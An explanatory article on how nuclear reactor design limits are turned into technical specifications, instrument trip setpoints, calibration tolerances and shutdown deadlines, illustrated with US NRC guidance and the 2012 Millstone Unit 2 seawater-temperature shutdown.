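# How design limits become monitored operating procedures in safety-critical systems

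## What is a design limit, and what must be added before anyone can operate by it?

A design limit is a bound that engineers set on a technical system, such as the highest temperature a fuel rod may reach, the highest water level behind a dam, or the top speed at which an automated vehicle may drive itself. Engineers set such limits wherever a failure could kill people or contaminate land. Developers of artificial intelligence have more recently begun to announce limits too, such as a level of ability beyond which they promise stronger safeguards. A limit in a design document has no effect until someone measures the right quantity, compares it with the right value, and knows what to do, and by when, if the measurement is out of bounds. Nuclear regulators have written rules for this step since the 1960s, so a reactor is a good example.

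### From design basis to safety limit

A pressurised water reactor heats water in its core and pumps it to steam generators, keeping it under enough pressure to prevent boiling. The heat comes from uranium fuel sealed in thin metal tubes, called cladding, which hold in the radioactive substances that build up in the fuel. If the cladding gets too hot, it can fail and release those substances into the cooling water.

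A plant's *design basis* is the functions its systems must perform, and the values or ranges the designers chose as bounds. For example, the cooling system must remove heat from the core, and one of its bounds is a maximum cladding temperature. The *safety analysis* is the calculations showing that the plant stays within its limits in normal use and in a defined set of accidents, such as a coolant pipe break. A *safety limit* is a bound on an important variable, set to protect a physical barrier against the release of radioactivity. A reactor that exceeds it must shut down.

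The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental body whose safety standards most of its member states use in their own regulations. Its 2022 guide, *Operational Limits and Conditions and Operating Procedures for Nuclear Power Plants* (SSG-70), recommends setting safety limits conservatively enough to account for all the uncertainties in the safety analysis, so that exceeding a single limit does not lead to unacceptable consequences. The reactor should still shut down if one is exceeded. The containment, the structure around the reactor, greatly affects how much radioactivity reaches the public. But losing it does not in itself damage the fuel cladding, so the IAEA places it among the limits for normal operation rather than the safety limits.

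The step from analysis to operating limit is short for some variables, such as coolant pressure, which a gauge can read. The *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains that if the safety analysis uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch (about 9.1 megapascals), the licence imposes the same limit.

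### Why operators cannot steer by cladding temperature

In the worked example annexed to SSG-70, operators monitor coolant temperature instead of cladding temperature, and the safety analysis supplies a correlation between the coolant reading and the highest cladding temperature in the core. The safety limit on cladding temperature is converted to an equivalent coolant temperature, which is no more accurate than the correlation used to derive it. Instruments also have errors, so the core may already be above the limit when the reading is slightly below it.

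Then there is delay. An operator needs time to notice an alarm and respond, and a safety system needs time between the signal and the effect. The temperature can go on rising throughout. Suppose, with figures invented for the purpose, that the cladding heats up by 5 °C per second and that protective action takes 4 seconds to have any effect. The cladding will then be 20 °C hotter when the action takes hold than it was when the signal came. In general:

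setting ≤ safety limit − (rate of rise × delay)

Here the protective action has to start at least 20 °C below the safety limit, not counting any allowance for instrument error or for heating that continues after the action takes effect.

### The four curves

The annex puts all this into one diagram. From the bottom up, its lines are the range of steady operation, the alarm setting, the operational limit, the safety system setting and the safety limit. The diagram gives no temperatures in degrees because the order of the lines is what matters. Four curves show how far a rising temperature might get.

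On the first curve, the reactor drifts out of its steady range, perhaps because the load has changed or the control system is out of balance, and the coolant temperature reaches the alarm setting. The operators then supplement the automatic controls to bring the temperature down before it reaches the operational limit. Such an alarm setting is an *action level*, a value set short of the limit. When a measurement reaches it, a defined response begins. The designers choose its position as a compromise, with enough margin below it that routine fluctuations do not keep setting off the alarm, and enough above it that a slow response still comes in time.

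The second curve passes the alarm setting and reaches the operational limit. The plant has now gone beyond what its operating rules permit in normal operation, but the operators are still responsible for correcting the temperature. There may be a further margin between this limit and the safety system setting, in which they can bring the temperature under control without triggering the safety system. Plant owners also want that margin because safety systems that start too often are themselves a problem.

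If the control system malfunctions or an operator makes a mistake, the temperature may follow the third curve up to the safety system setting, at point A. Automatic protection starts there, whatever the operators are doing. For many variables, the reactor shuts itself down. Engineers call the instrument setting that starts this action the *trip setpoint*. The action takes effect only later, at point B, and must be strong enough to reverse the temperature rise before it reaches the safety limit. The IAEA does not rule out local fuel damage even on this curve.

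The fourth curve shows an accident more severe than those the plant was designed for. No setting keeps the cladding within the safety limit, and significant releases may follow. Other variables may trigger additional safety systems, and the staff may turn to accident management to limit the consequences. The settings below the safety limit therefore give assurance only against events included in the safety analysis.

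### What goes into the licence

In the United States, these lines and the duties attached to them are part of the reactor's licence. Section 50.36 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Technical specifications*, dates from 1968. It requires each licence to include *technical specifications*, which list the reactor's limits, checks and required actions and must be derived from the safety analysis. The IAEA calls much the same thing "operational limits and conditions". The table sets the main US categories beside the five elements in the IAEA guide SSG-70. SSG-70 takes these elements from the IAEA's requirements for plant operation, which are worded as binding.

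| Purpose | US rule, 10 CFR 50.36(c) | IAEA, SSG-70 |
|---|---|---|
| Protect a barrier against release | Safety limits | Safety limits |
| Start automatic protection in time | Limiting safety system settings (same category as safety limits) | Limiting settings for safety systems |
| Keep the plant in the condition that the safety analysis assumes | Limiting conditions for operation | Limits and conditions for normal operation |
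| Show that the plant meets its limits | Surveillance requirements | Surveillance and testing requirements |
| Respond to a deviation | No separate category; part of the limiting conditions for operation | Action statements |
| Preserve materials and geometry that affect safety | Design features | Not among the five |
| Organise the work, keep records, report | Administrative controls | Not among the five |

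The *limiting condition for operation* (LCO), in the third row, is the lowest equipment capability or performance level with which a reactor may keep running without remedial action. A safety limit concerns the state of the core or its coolant, while an LCO often concerns the equipment that protects them, such as how many emergency pumps must be ready to start. LCOs are needed because every accident calculation assumes certain starting conditions. If a calculation assumes a certain coolant temperature and two working pumps, it doesn't show that a plant running hotter with one pump is safe. Section 50.36 therefore requires an LCO for any process variable, design feature or operating restriction that is a starting condition in the analysis of an accident threatening a barrier. It also requires one for the main equipment that limits such an accident, for control-room instruments that detect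 serious deterioration of the coolant system's pressure boundary, and for anything else that operating experience or a probabilistic risk assessment has shown to be significant for public safety.

When a reactor does not meet an LCO, the licensee must shut it down or take a remedial action that the technical specifications permit. In the standard format that the NRC manual describes, each LCO has a three-column table listing the condition, the *required action*, and the *completion time*, which is the time allowed for that action. A separate table lists the *surveillance requirements*, which are tests, calibrations or inspections done at stated intervals to show whether the plant meets a limit.

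### Two tests of a usable limit

Vague entries could make a plant hard to operate even if every row of the table were filled in, so the IAEA adds two tests for how the entries are worded.

First, the limit should use values that people can measure or identify directly. Where that is impossible, the plant should provide a table, diagram or computing method that links the limiting variable to reactor power or another measurable quantity. Cladding temperature meets this requirement only in the second way, through the correlation.

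The other test is that the wording should leave no doubt whether a breach has occurred. An instruction to keep the coolant below a stated temperature passes, but "maintain adequate cooling" fails because two competent operators could look at the same panel and disagree about whether the cooling is adequate.

Neither test helps when operators cannot tell what state the plant is in. The IAEA recommends that if staff do not understand the plant's condition, cannot establish whether it is within its limits, or see it behave in an unpredicted way, they should bring it to a *safe state* without delay. A safe state is the condition to which operators bring a system when it does not meet its limits or when they do not understand what it is doing. For a reactor this often means shutdown, though reducing power is sometimes enough.

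### The duty to translate

A well-worded limit can still be wrong. Somebody may copy a number from a superseded calculation, or write a procedure that sends the operator to the wrong gauge. Appendix B to Part 50 of the same Title 10 contains the US quality assurance rules for nuclear plants. For the equipment it covers, Criterion III requires the design basis to be "correctly translated into specifications, drawings, procedures, and instructions". *Translation* here means the whole step from a design limit to written instructions for measuring and acting. Section 50.36 sets the kinds of entry a licence must have, and the word "correctly" in Criterion III adds that the instructions in the control room must match what the designers decided.

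In July 2026 the NRC proposed a large revision of its reactor rules, which would add a streamlined quality assurance appendix as an alternative to the existing one, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). Comments were due by 31 August.

The international requirement is also being revised, but the revision has not taken effect. The IAEA's five elements come from its requirements for plant operation, SSR-2/2 (Rev. 1), and GRS, a German nuclear safety organisation, lists the February 2016 edition as the published one. The proposed replacement, draft DS532 of the IAEA's *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants*, keeps all five. It adds "timeliness" to the action statements, in proportion to the safety significance of the deviation, and introduces a sixth element for organisational requirements such as minimum staffing. It also explicitly requires the plant's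 operation to conform to the design basis, where the current text refers to "design assumptions and intent". For first-of-a-kind systems, it would require limits that are conservative at first and adjusted as operating experience accumulates. Member states had until 5 December 2025 to comment, according to the IAEA's *Explanatory Note*, and the agency's Board of Governors must approve the text before publication.

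### Six items

A maximum cladding temperature gives an operator only a permitted value. The following checklist combines the US and IAEA texts to show what else the operator needs. Neither body has issued it in this form, but each item has a basis in at least one of the texts.

1. **The quantity measured.** Operators must be able to read it, or to derive it from something they can read by a stated method.
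2. **The permitted value.** This is a number, a range or a minimum set of working equipment, worded so that a breach is unmistakable.
3. **The check and its interval.** Both texts require surveillance. The IAEA recommends setting the frequency of tests by the safety importance of the equipment and by a reliability analysis.
4. **The action.** It may be a shutdown, a reduction in power or some other remedial step, but somebody must have chosen it in advance.
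5. **The deadline.** Section 50.36 contains no time limits for remedial action, and US plants find them in the completion times of their own technical specifications. The IAEA recommends that every plant state the time allowed.
6. **Who may allow operation to resume.** After a reactor has exceeded a safety limit, US law reserves this decision to the NRC. The IAEA asks for an evaluation and for approval under the plant's established procedures, which can leave the decision with the operating organisation. A missed LCO is a milder matter: under section 50.36 the remedial action lasts until the plant can meet the condition again, and the rule demands no separate authorisation from the NRC.

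## How does a limit become a setting on an instrument?

A trip setpoint has to allow for both delay and instrument error. US plants work back from the safety limit in two stages. The safety analysis allows for the delay, and a separate calculation allows for the error.

### From safety limit to trip setpoint

Suppose the coolant pressure in a reactor starts to rise. The safety analysis assumes that protective action starts when the pressure reaches a certain value, the *analytical limit*, and needs a stated time to take effect. Analysts calculate the most extreme values that pressure, temperature and other variables then reach, and compare them with the safety limits. Analytical limits and safety limits therefore often apply to different variables, as an anonymous commenter pointed out in the NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1363* (2021). For example, an analytical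 limit on pressure may protect a safety limit on fuel temperature. What follows assumes that the safety analysis is correct.

The chain of equipment from sensor to trip signal is a *channel*, or loop. It rarely trips at exactly the value on its setting. Paul Rebstock, an NRC engineer, led the drafting of a guide on setpoints that the agency never issued. A 2015 version, released among the NRC's *DG-1363 Nonconcurrence Support Documents*, puts the problem in one line:

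actual trip point = measured setpoint + unknown error

The setpoint is a fixed number, but the actual trip point differs from one occasion to the next. (A notice on the released papers describes them as their author's opinion, without regulatory significance.)

Engineers estimate how large the error could credibly be and call the result the *total loop uncertainty*. It covers the inaccuracy of the sensor and electronics, errors made in calibration, drift between calibrations, and the effect of heat or radiation on the instrument during an accident. For a variable that is dangerous when high:

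limiting trip setpoint = analytical limit − total loop uncertainty

For a variable that is dangerous when low, such as a water level, engineers add the uncertainty instead. The *limiting trip setpoint* is the least cautious setting the calculation permits. Plant staff then choose a *nominal trip setpoint*, the value technicians aim for. It may equal the limiting setpoint or be more cautious, but too much extra margin causes needless trips.

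### Adding up the errors

The current US guidance on this calculation is the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.105, Revision 4, *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021). It endorses a 2018 standard from the International Society of Automation (ISA). Plants may use another method if they can justify it.

Random errors are as likely to push the reading up as down, while a *bias* always pushes it the same way. The usual formula treats the two differently:

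total loop uncertainty = √(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) + bias

Here e₁ to eₙ are independent random errors. They seldom all reach their extremes in the same direction at once, so errors of 3 and 4 units combine to 5 units rather than 7. Errors with a common cause, such as the temperature of a shared room, are not independent, and engineers normally add them directly. Rebstock's draft also required each error to follow a normal distribution or lie within such a distribution. The square-root method leaves more operating room than simple addition, and Westinghouse, the reactor manufacturer, named increased margin as a direct benefit.

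The result is only as accurate as its inputs. The 2018 standard requires each random term to bound the error "with a 95-percent probability, at a 95-percent confidence level", a rule known as the *95/95 criterion*. The first figure is the share of all possible errors that must fall within the stated range. The second is how confident the engineers must be that a range estimated from a limited sample contains that share. For normally distributed errors and unlimited data, the range extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of the average. For a sample of ten measurements, standard statistical tables give about 3.4 instead, because ten readings may happen to lie closer together than the errors usually do.

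Engineers sometimes have too little data to make a statistical estimate, for example of how an instrument behaves in an earthquake. Under the standard, they may then use a bounding value if they document its basis. In Rebstock's draft, this value was expected to be at least as large as the largest observed error.

### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. A reactor trips on high coolant pressure, with an analytical limit of 2,400 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure, here about 16.5 megapascals). The instrument's measuring range, or span, is 800 psi, so 1% of span is 8 psi. Sensor, electronics and calibration each contribute a random error of 0.5% of span, and there is a bias of 0.3%. The manufacturer specifies drift of 0.25% of span per six months, but the plant calibrates the instrument only every 24 months, so the engineers must combine the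 drift from four six-month periods. They can do this in two ways.

| Step | Drift added linearly | Drift combined by root-sum-square |
|---|---|---|
| Drift over 24 months | 4 × 0.25% = 1.0% | √(4 × 0.25²) = 0.5% |
| All random errors | √(3 × 0.5² + 1.0²) = 1.32% | √(3 × 0.5² + 0.5²) = 1.0% |
| Total with 0.3% bias | 1.62% | 1.3% |
| Margin below the analytical limit | 13.0 psi | 10.4 psi |
| Limiting trip setpoint | 2,387.0 psig | 2,389.6 psig |

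Adding every error directly, with no square roots at all, would give 2.8% of span, or 22.4 psi.

### The dispute over drift

The two columns differ by 2.6 psi because they assume different kinds of drift between calibrations. Linear addition is right if the instrument drifts steadily in one direction, since four periods then produce four times the drift of one. Root-sum-square is right if each period's shift is random and unrelated to the one before, since the shifts then partly cancel.

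The NRC uses the same drift specification, 0.25% per six months over 24 months, to illustrate a disagreement between its staff and outside parties. The 2021 guide describes both methods and does not choose between them.

Rebstock's draft preferred linear addition unless a plant could show that another method was reasonable. The argument appears in the accompanying draft replies to public comments, which are also among the NRC's *DG-1363 Nonconcurrence Support Documents*. A manufacturer can describe the same instrument as drifting 1% per year or 0.5% per six months. Combining two six-month figures by root-sum-square gives only 0.71% per year, almost 30% too low. The shortfall grows as the period gets shorter, so a twelfth of a percent per month would come to 0.29% per year. Anyone using root-sum-square must therefore justify the length of the period and show that the shifts are random from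 one period to the next.

Some commenters replied that drift is unrelated to time, and others preferred to use plants' own calibration records. The draft replies conceded that early industry results suggested a nonlinear relationship between drift and time for some devices, and the draft guide was changed to allow alternatives.

Better drift data could settle the choice between linear addition and root-sum-square for each device. According to a comment the NRC received in 2020, the Electric Power Research Institute had studied drift for years. Its representative had told an NRC advisory committee in November 2019 that non-disclosure agreements prevented it from sharing the raw data. The NRC answered that the choice of performance data was outside the guide's scope. Without such data, linear addition is the sounder choice for the safety margin, because root-sum-square assumes a randomness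 that nobody has demonstrated.

Small differences in accuracy are worth money to a plant. Another commenter listed more than 20 plants that had won approval to raise their maximum power, by up to 1.7%, after accounting for the errors of a more precise flow meter. The same commenter recalled that in 2006 the LaSalle plant in Illinois asked to raise the temperature limit on its cooling water from 100 to 101.5 °F, relying on better thermometers. The NRC refused, finding that LaSalle had not shown the instruments to be accurate enough to justify the smaller margin.

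### What the technician does

At each calibration, a technician finds the value at which the channel trips (the *as-found* setting), adjusts it if necessary, and records where it ends up (the *as-left* setting). Three bounds apply:

- The *as-left tolerance* is the band around the nominal setpoint within which the technician must leave the setting, since nobody can adjust an instrument to an exact value.
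- The *as-found tolerance* is the furthest that a healthy instrument should have moved since the last calibration, in either direction.
- The *allowable value* is the least cautious as-found setting at which the channel still counts as operable, meaning able to perform its safety function.

Suppose the plant in the invented example takes the lower limiting setpoint, 2,387 psig, and chooses a nominal setpoint of 2,380 psig. The as-left tolerance is ±4 psi and the as-found tolerance is ±8 psi. The allowable value is the limiting setpoint plus the as-found tolerance, or 2,395 psig. The responses in the table follow the NRC's *Reactor Core Isolation Cooling (RCIC) System Instrumentation* (2004), a marked-up explanation of licence requirements for one emergency cooling system. They also follow the licence notes described below the table.

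| Technician finds | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2,386 psig | Movement within the expected range | Reset to between 2,376 and 2,384 |
| 2,391 psig | More movement than expected, but short of the allowable value | Reset, enter in the plant's corrective action programme, and decide immediately whether the channel is operable |
| 2,370 psig | More movement than expected, in the safe direction | Same as for 2,391 |
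| 2,397 psig | Beyond the allowable value | Declare the channel inoperable and take the actions the licence requires |
| A setting that will not return to the as-left band | The channel cannot be relied on until the next test | Declare it inoperable |

A setting of 2,370 psig would trip the reactor early, so it poses no immediate danger. But a properly working instrument should not have moved 10 psi, and whatever caused the change could move it the other way next time.

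Many plants used to check instruments only against the allowable value. In this example, an instrument that moved from 2,380 to 2,394 psig would have passed, although it had moved 14 psi and the calculated maximum was 8. The extra margin in the nominal setpoint would have hidden the fault. In 2006 NRC staff addressed this in Regulatory Issue Summary 2006-17, which made the as-found tolerance the benchmark for judging a channel. If the as-found setting is outside a two-sided band, the plant must evaluate the channel immediately, before returning it to service.

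The Technical Specifications Task Force (TSTF), an industry group, turned this position into licence wording in TSTF-493, which adds two notes to the surveillance requirements. One requires an evaluation when the as-found setting is out of tolerance, and the other requires the technician to return the setting to the as-left band or declare the channel inoperable. In a marked-up Revision 2, the TSTF called the document a compromise and said that the industry did not share the NRC's concern.

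The final Revision 4 gave plants two options, as set out in the NRC's *Notice of Availability of the Models for Plant-Specific Adoption of Technical Specifications* (2010). Under Option A, a plant adds the notes to its licence. If it changes any setpoints, it must send the NRC summary calculations for the limiting and nominal setpoints, the allowable value and both tolerances. If it does not change them, it need not submit calculations, so it could adopt the new test without the NRC rechecking the old numbers. Option B lets a plant keep its setpoints in a separate control programme and revise them without a licence amendment, provided it uses a calculation method the NRC has approved.

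### Why the test tolerance should be small and the safety allowance large

The example deliberately uses the smaller estimate of drift for the as-found tolerance of ±8 psi and the larger one for the limiting setpoint of 2,387 psig. According to a footnote in the 2018 standard, which the NRC quotes in its guide, a conservative estimate for the safety margin is a large one, whereas a performance test needs a small one so that the tolerance does not mask poor performance.

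Using the larger drift estimate for both purposes would widen the as-found tolerance to ±10.6 psi, if the test covers all the random errors in the example. A faulty instrument that had moved 9 psi would then pass, though it would fail with a tolerance of ±8 psi.

Plants' own calibration records carry a similar risk. The change a technician measures includes the effects of room temperature and test equipment errors as well as drift. Treating the whole change as drift overestimates the drift, which makes the setpoint more cautious but also makes the instrument's calibration test too lenient.

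A tolerance can also be so tight that healthy instruments are sent for investigation. The band in Rebstock's draft was meant to contain 95% of the movements of a properly working instrument, so such an instrument would give a false alarm in 5% of tests. The result also depends on the point from which movement is measured. Suppose a technician leaves the example instrument at 2,384 psig, which is allowed, and it drifts 6 psi to 2,390. The movement is within tolerance if measured from 2,384, but not if measured from the nominal 2,380. The NRC's draft replies give an informal estimate that measuring from the nominal setpoint raises the rate of false detections by about 250% and reduces the detection of real faults by less than 10%.

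### What went wrong in practice

A commenter on the new guide recalled that the drift of protective settings outside their licence limits was the abnormal occurrence US plants reported most often between January 1972 and June 1973. The ISA set up a subcommittee on drift in 1975. The NRC made drift a generic safety issue but closed it without new requirements, according to its *Issue 3 Set Point Drift Instrumentation*, which cites a 1986 memorandum.

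The 2021 guide describes the later discovery that many older plants had set their allowable values without a consistent, formal analysis of instrument errors. A channel could therefore pass its test even though no one had shown that its allowable value protected the analytical limit. Inadequate allowances for drift and changing conditions caused operational problems, and some settings may have let plants run outside their licence limits.

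Plants then set up formal programmes to calculate their setpoints, and found that the settings in their calibration procedures conflicted with the engineering calculations. The NRC attributes this partly to wrong acceptance criteria in the test procedures and partly to confusion about how the as-found setting relates to the allowable value. Because the calculations had not been translated correctly into procedures, a technician could follow a procedure exactly and still leave the instrument at a value the calculation did not support.

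Published methods could also be wrong. In September 2002 the NRC raised a concern that some methods for calculating allowable values in an ISA recommended practice might not be conservative. According to the draft replies of 2015, the NRC showed that one of them, "Method 3", was inherently non-conservative, and the ISA later removed all three methods from the document. Plants had already used Method 3. The plant operator AmerGen told the NRC that two of its existing Method 3 calculations supported allowable values then in force. After discussions with the agency, AmerGen considered adding a note to its calibration requirements.

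### The staff nonconcurrence

Rebstock's draft first appeared in June 2014 as the NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (DG-1141) and drew more than 600 comments. The NRC abandoned it because the ISA was about to revise its standard. The NRC then wrote a much shorter draft, DG-1363, which endorsed the 2018 standard without exceptions and became the 2021 guide.

An NRC employee who disagrees with a document can file a formal *nonconcurrence*, as Rebstock did against DG-1363. The agency's notice on the supporting papers mentions "two specific aspects" in dispute but does not name them. One public commenter read the statement as a call for something stricter than the 95/95 criterion. The supporting papers do contain a long argument about probability.

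That argument assumes that random errors are symmetric, so a range that contains 95% of them leaves 2.5% outside on each side. If the setpoint differs from the analytical limit by the total loop uncertainty, only 2.5% of trips should come too late. GE Hitachi, a reactor supplier, objected in 2014 that earlier guidance required a 95% chance of a timely trip, not 97.5%. Its method would use 1.645 standard deviations instead of 1.96, which would cut the margin in the worked example from 13.0 to 11.3 psi. The company argued that the stricter figure added almost nothing to safety and could cause significantly more needless trips. According to the draft replies, the 97.5% figure followed from the ISA's rule that the whole uncertainty must separate the setpoint from the analytical limit, and was not a new requirement.

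Reactors use more than one channel, so the draft replies also include an estimate for a four-channel system that acts when any two channels trip. This system is late only if at least three channels are late. If the channels' errors are independent, that happens about once in 16,000 demands when each channel has a 2.5% chance of being late, and about once in 2,100 when each has a 5% chance. The second rate is 7.85 times the first, an increase too large to accept casually, according to the draft replies.

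The NRC concluded that the nonconcurrence required no changes to DG-1363. It replied that the 95/95 criterion is based on an existing regulation on nuclear fuel storage, which a guidance document cannot change. The criterion applies to each channel separately, and together with redundant channels it gives reasonable assurance of adequate protection. The agency also agreed to publish the papers Rebstock had cited.

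The NRC's reliance on redundancy is reasonable as long as the channels err independently, since even the worse of the two estimates is small. But four sensors of the same model, calibrated with the same faulty gauge, could all be late at once, and neither estimate covers that case. The final guide doesn't say whether the multiplier should be 1.645 or 1.96, so the choice still depends on how each plant and its NRC reviewers interpret the standard.

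## How are the follow-up action and its deadline chosen?

An automatic trip needs no decision from the operators, but many other limits in a reactor's licence concern slower problems, such as a broken pump or warming seawater. For these, the licence must specify what people should do and how many hours or days they have to do it. US plants keep these instructions in their limiting conditions for operation (LCOs). Some deadlines are based on engineering judgement, and others on a calculation of the risk of waiting.

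### Which limits get an LCO

Under section 50.36 of the Code of Federal Regulations, an item needs an LCO if it meets at least one of four criteria.

| Criterion | What it covers | Why it needs an LCO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Installed instruments that show the control room a significant deterioration of the coolant system's pressure boundary | Without them, operators may not learn of a developing failure |
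| 2 | A process variable, design feature or operating restriction that is a starting condition in the accident analysis | The calculation is valid only from that starting point |
| 3 | Equipment on the "primary success path", meaning the equipment that the analysis relies on to limit an accident | The calculation assumes that it works |
| 4 | Equipment that operating experience or a probabilistic risk assessment has shown to be significant for public safety | The accident analysis may not have relied on it |

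A *probabilistic risk assessment* estimates how often combinations of failures would lead to an accident such as core damage. Criterion 4 therefore covers backup equipment that criterion 3 leaves out.

The NRC added the criteria to section 50.36 in July 1995. Until then, the section had defined an LCO without giving a test for what needed one. Plants licensed before 18 August 1995 did not have to rewrite their specifications to fit the criteria. According to the NRC's training manual, each plant at first had its own custom specifications, which varied greatly in content, and plant staff and inspectors interpreted them differently. Standard texts followed in the 1970s and improved ones in 1995. Because every revision of a licence costs money and can take considerable time, the manual recommends moving out items that do not meet the criteria or that another process can control. Fire suppression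 systems, for example, were once in the standard specifications. Many utilities now keep such items in a separate manual, which they can change without a licence amendment. This shortens the licence, but the NRC no longer approves each change to those items.

Part 53, a newer set of licensing rules for commercial nuclear plants, bases its requirements on how equipment is classified. Section 53.710 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Maintaining capabilities and availability of structures, systems, and components*, requires a limiting condition for operation (LCO) and surveillance requirements for every item classed as safety-related. The LCO is the lowest capability at which the plant still meets its safety criteria in the accidents it was designed for. The technical specifications must also limit the amount of radioactive material that could cause an excessive release.

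Part 53 puts equipment that is significant for safety but not classed as safety-related under separate control measures, including "availability controls". A pump that only a risk assessment shows to be important would need an LCO under Part 50, but might need only an availability control under Part 53. Like section 50.36, section 53.710 leaves the deadlines for remedial action to each plant's technical specifications.

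### One LCO in full

Unit 2 of Millstone Power Station, on the Connecticut shore of Long Island Sound, is a pressurised water reactor. It uses the Sound as its *ultimate heat sink*, the body of water that absorbs heat from the safety systems in normal operation and in an accident. Pumps send seawater through the *service water system*, which cools the emergency diesel generators and a closed water loop in the reactor building. Warmer seawater removes less heat at the same flow rate.

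In 2012 the limit on seawater temperature was 75 °F (24 °C). According to licence pages from 1997, the maximum temperature is based on the requirement that the sink can supply cooling water for 30 days without any safety-related equipment exceeding its design temperature. The seawater temperature fits criterion 2 because it is a starting condition, and the pumps and coolers fit criterion 3.

The NRC's model texts use the three-column format and put plant-specific values in brackets. The latest model for Unit 2's type of reactor is Revision 5 of the NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications* (2021). Unit 2's own licence uses an older layout, so the table converts the unit's 2012 rule to the three-column format. The rule is taken from the summary in Josephine Ambrosini's *Millstone U2 Ultimate Heat Sink Temperature Potential Licensing Actions* (2012), an email from the NRC's senior resident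 inspector at the plant.

| Condition | Required action | Completion time |
|---|---|---|
| A. Water above 75 °F, but no higher than 77 °F | Verify that the average over the past 24 hours is 75 °F or less | Once per hour |
| B. 24-hour average above 75 °F, or water above 77 °F | B.1 Bring the reactor to hot standby, **and** | 6 hours |
| | B.2 Bring it to cold shutdown | The following 30 hours |

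In *hot standby*, the nuclear reaction has stopped but the coolant is still at 300 °F (149 °C) or more. In *cold shutdown*, the coolant is below 200 °F (93 °C). These temperatures apply to Unit 2's reactor type.

The rule uses an average because the water temperature rises and falls during the day, and a brief afternoon peak matters less than a warm week. But an average responds slowly, so the 77 °F cap applies to the current temperature. The checks also became more demanding as the water warmed. Once the highest valid water temperature reading in the control room passed 70 °F, staff had to use thermometers on the service water pipes instead.

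### The shutdown of August 2012

The rule forced Unit 2 to shut down during the hot summer of 2012. Dominion, the plant's owner, had first tried to gain some margin by asking the NRC in July to let it average several temperature readings instead of using the single highest valid one. The NRC agreed on 10 August in an emergency amendment, James Kim's *Millstone Power Station Unit 2* (2012), which left the limits of 75 and 77 °F unchanged.

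The NRC staff reasoned that the two running pumps are the same size and draw from the same place, so the water in their pipes should be nearly the same temperature. If temperatures at the intake might be uneven, the plant still had to use the highest reading, with an allowance for instrument error. The reviewers also checked the thermometers. The standard documentation for one transmitter did not list the type of sensor connected to it, and Dominion explained that it had ordered the transmitter specially.

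On the morning of 10 August, the highest-reading method gave a 24-hour average of 74.25 °F and the new method gave 73.97 °F. Dominion had also been using an internal limit of 74.5 °F, which left 0.5 °F for instrument error, to stay below 75 °F. A new analysis and the averaging of readings reduced that allowance to 0.1 °F, so Dominion raised the internal limit to 74.9 °F.

These changes delayed the shutdown only briefly. The times below come from Ambrosini's *Millstone Unit 2 UHS* (2012), an update sent that weekend.

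| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 August, 21:30 | The average passed 74.9 °F, which gave operators six hours to reach hot standby |
| 12 August, 00:44 | Operators began to shut down |
| 02:55 | The average was back within the limit, and operators held the reactor at about 65% power |
| 08:30 | The average reached 74.94 °F, and a new six-hour period began |
| 13:46 | The reactor reached hot standby |

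The NRC's *Event Notification Report for August 13, 2012* (2012) puts the second breach at 09:43 instead of 08:30. The operators met the six-hour deadline on either account. When they made their first report that night, the bay was already slightly below 75 °F, but the average was still above it.

If the temperature hovers around the limit, the six-hour period can restart at every crossing, so the rule is weak against slow fluctuations. Dominion made up for this weakness during the second shutdown by deciding to continue to hot standby even if the water cooled. The licence did not require this, but Dominion wanted to avoid repeatedly reversing the shutdown.

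Dominion had also considered asking for a notice of enforcement discretion, by which the NRC agrees not to enforce a requirement for a time. It thought of arguing that the risk was low enough for the plant to keep running at 77 °F until the weather cooled. Ambrosini doubted that this would succeed, because no completed analysis showed that warmer water would not compromise safety. The news site CT Mirror later reported that the water briefly reached 77 °F a day or two into the shutdown.

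Because this was an LCO and not a safety limit, Dominion could restart without separate NRC authorisation. Ambrosini and Kim's *Millstone UHS Current Status* (2012) lists the two options Dominion had on 16 August. It could wait until at least 10 September, or it could restart once the 24-hour average had stayed at or below 73 °F for three days, with no significant warming forecast for the next ten. The second option, which Dominion was said to favour, was stricter than the licence. According to The Day's *Millstone's Unit 2 back in operation* (2012), Unit 2 returned to full power on 25 August, and the water was about 72 °F two days later.

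### Raising the limit

An emergency amendment is available only if the owner could not reasonably have applied earlier. The NRC accepted the weather as a sufficient reason because July had been the hottest on record in the contiguous United States and the Sound was 1.7 °F warmer than normal. The week of the breach was hard to predict, but the problem had been known for 17 years. A 1995 NRC evaluation for the neighbouring Unit 3 records that the Sound had approached 75 °F in July 1994 and that the water might exceed the limit in future.

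In May 2013 Dominion applied to raise Unit 2's limit to 80 °F (27 °C). It proposed a simpler action, with no 24-hour average or hourly check. Whenever the water was above 80 °F, the reactor would have to reach hot standby within 6 hours and cold shutdown within the following 30 hours.

The NRC asked for data on every safety-related heat exchanger cooled by seawater, and Dominion replied in Eugene Grecheck's *Supplement to License Amendment Request for Changes to Technical Specification 3/4.7.11* (2013). The manufacturer's 1971 data sheet for the diesel generators' air coolers assumed seawater at 75 °F, but Dominion said the generators would not need a lower power rating at 80 °F. Each of the three main heat exchangers for the reactor building has 1,637 tubes, and the plant may plug up to 163 of them if they leak. It had plugged 15 tubes in one exchanger, none in another and 65 in the third.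 For a major coolant leak, the design required at least 7,570 gallons of seawater a minute through each exchanger, and the actual flows were 1–2% above that minimum.

The NRC approved the higher cooling-water temperature limit for Unit 2 in April 2014. It was the first such increase at any of the 13 US nuclear plants on marine waters, according to The Day's *Millstone 2 may now use warmer cooling water*. In July, the NRC approved the same limit for Unit 3, with the same 6-hour and 30-hour deadlines, according to The Day's *NRC permits Millstone Unit 3 to increase temperature limit of L.I. Sound* (2014).

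The NRC thus allowed within weeks a better estimate of the temperature, but took almost a year to approve a higher limit, after a review of the equipment that the limit protected. It was sensible to treat the two changes differently, but averaging the readings removed a small hidden margin, because the highest reading had usually overstated the temperature of the water as a whole.

### When no listed action fits

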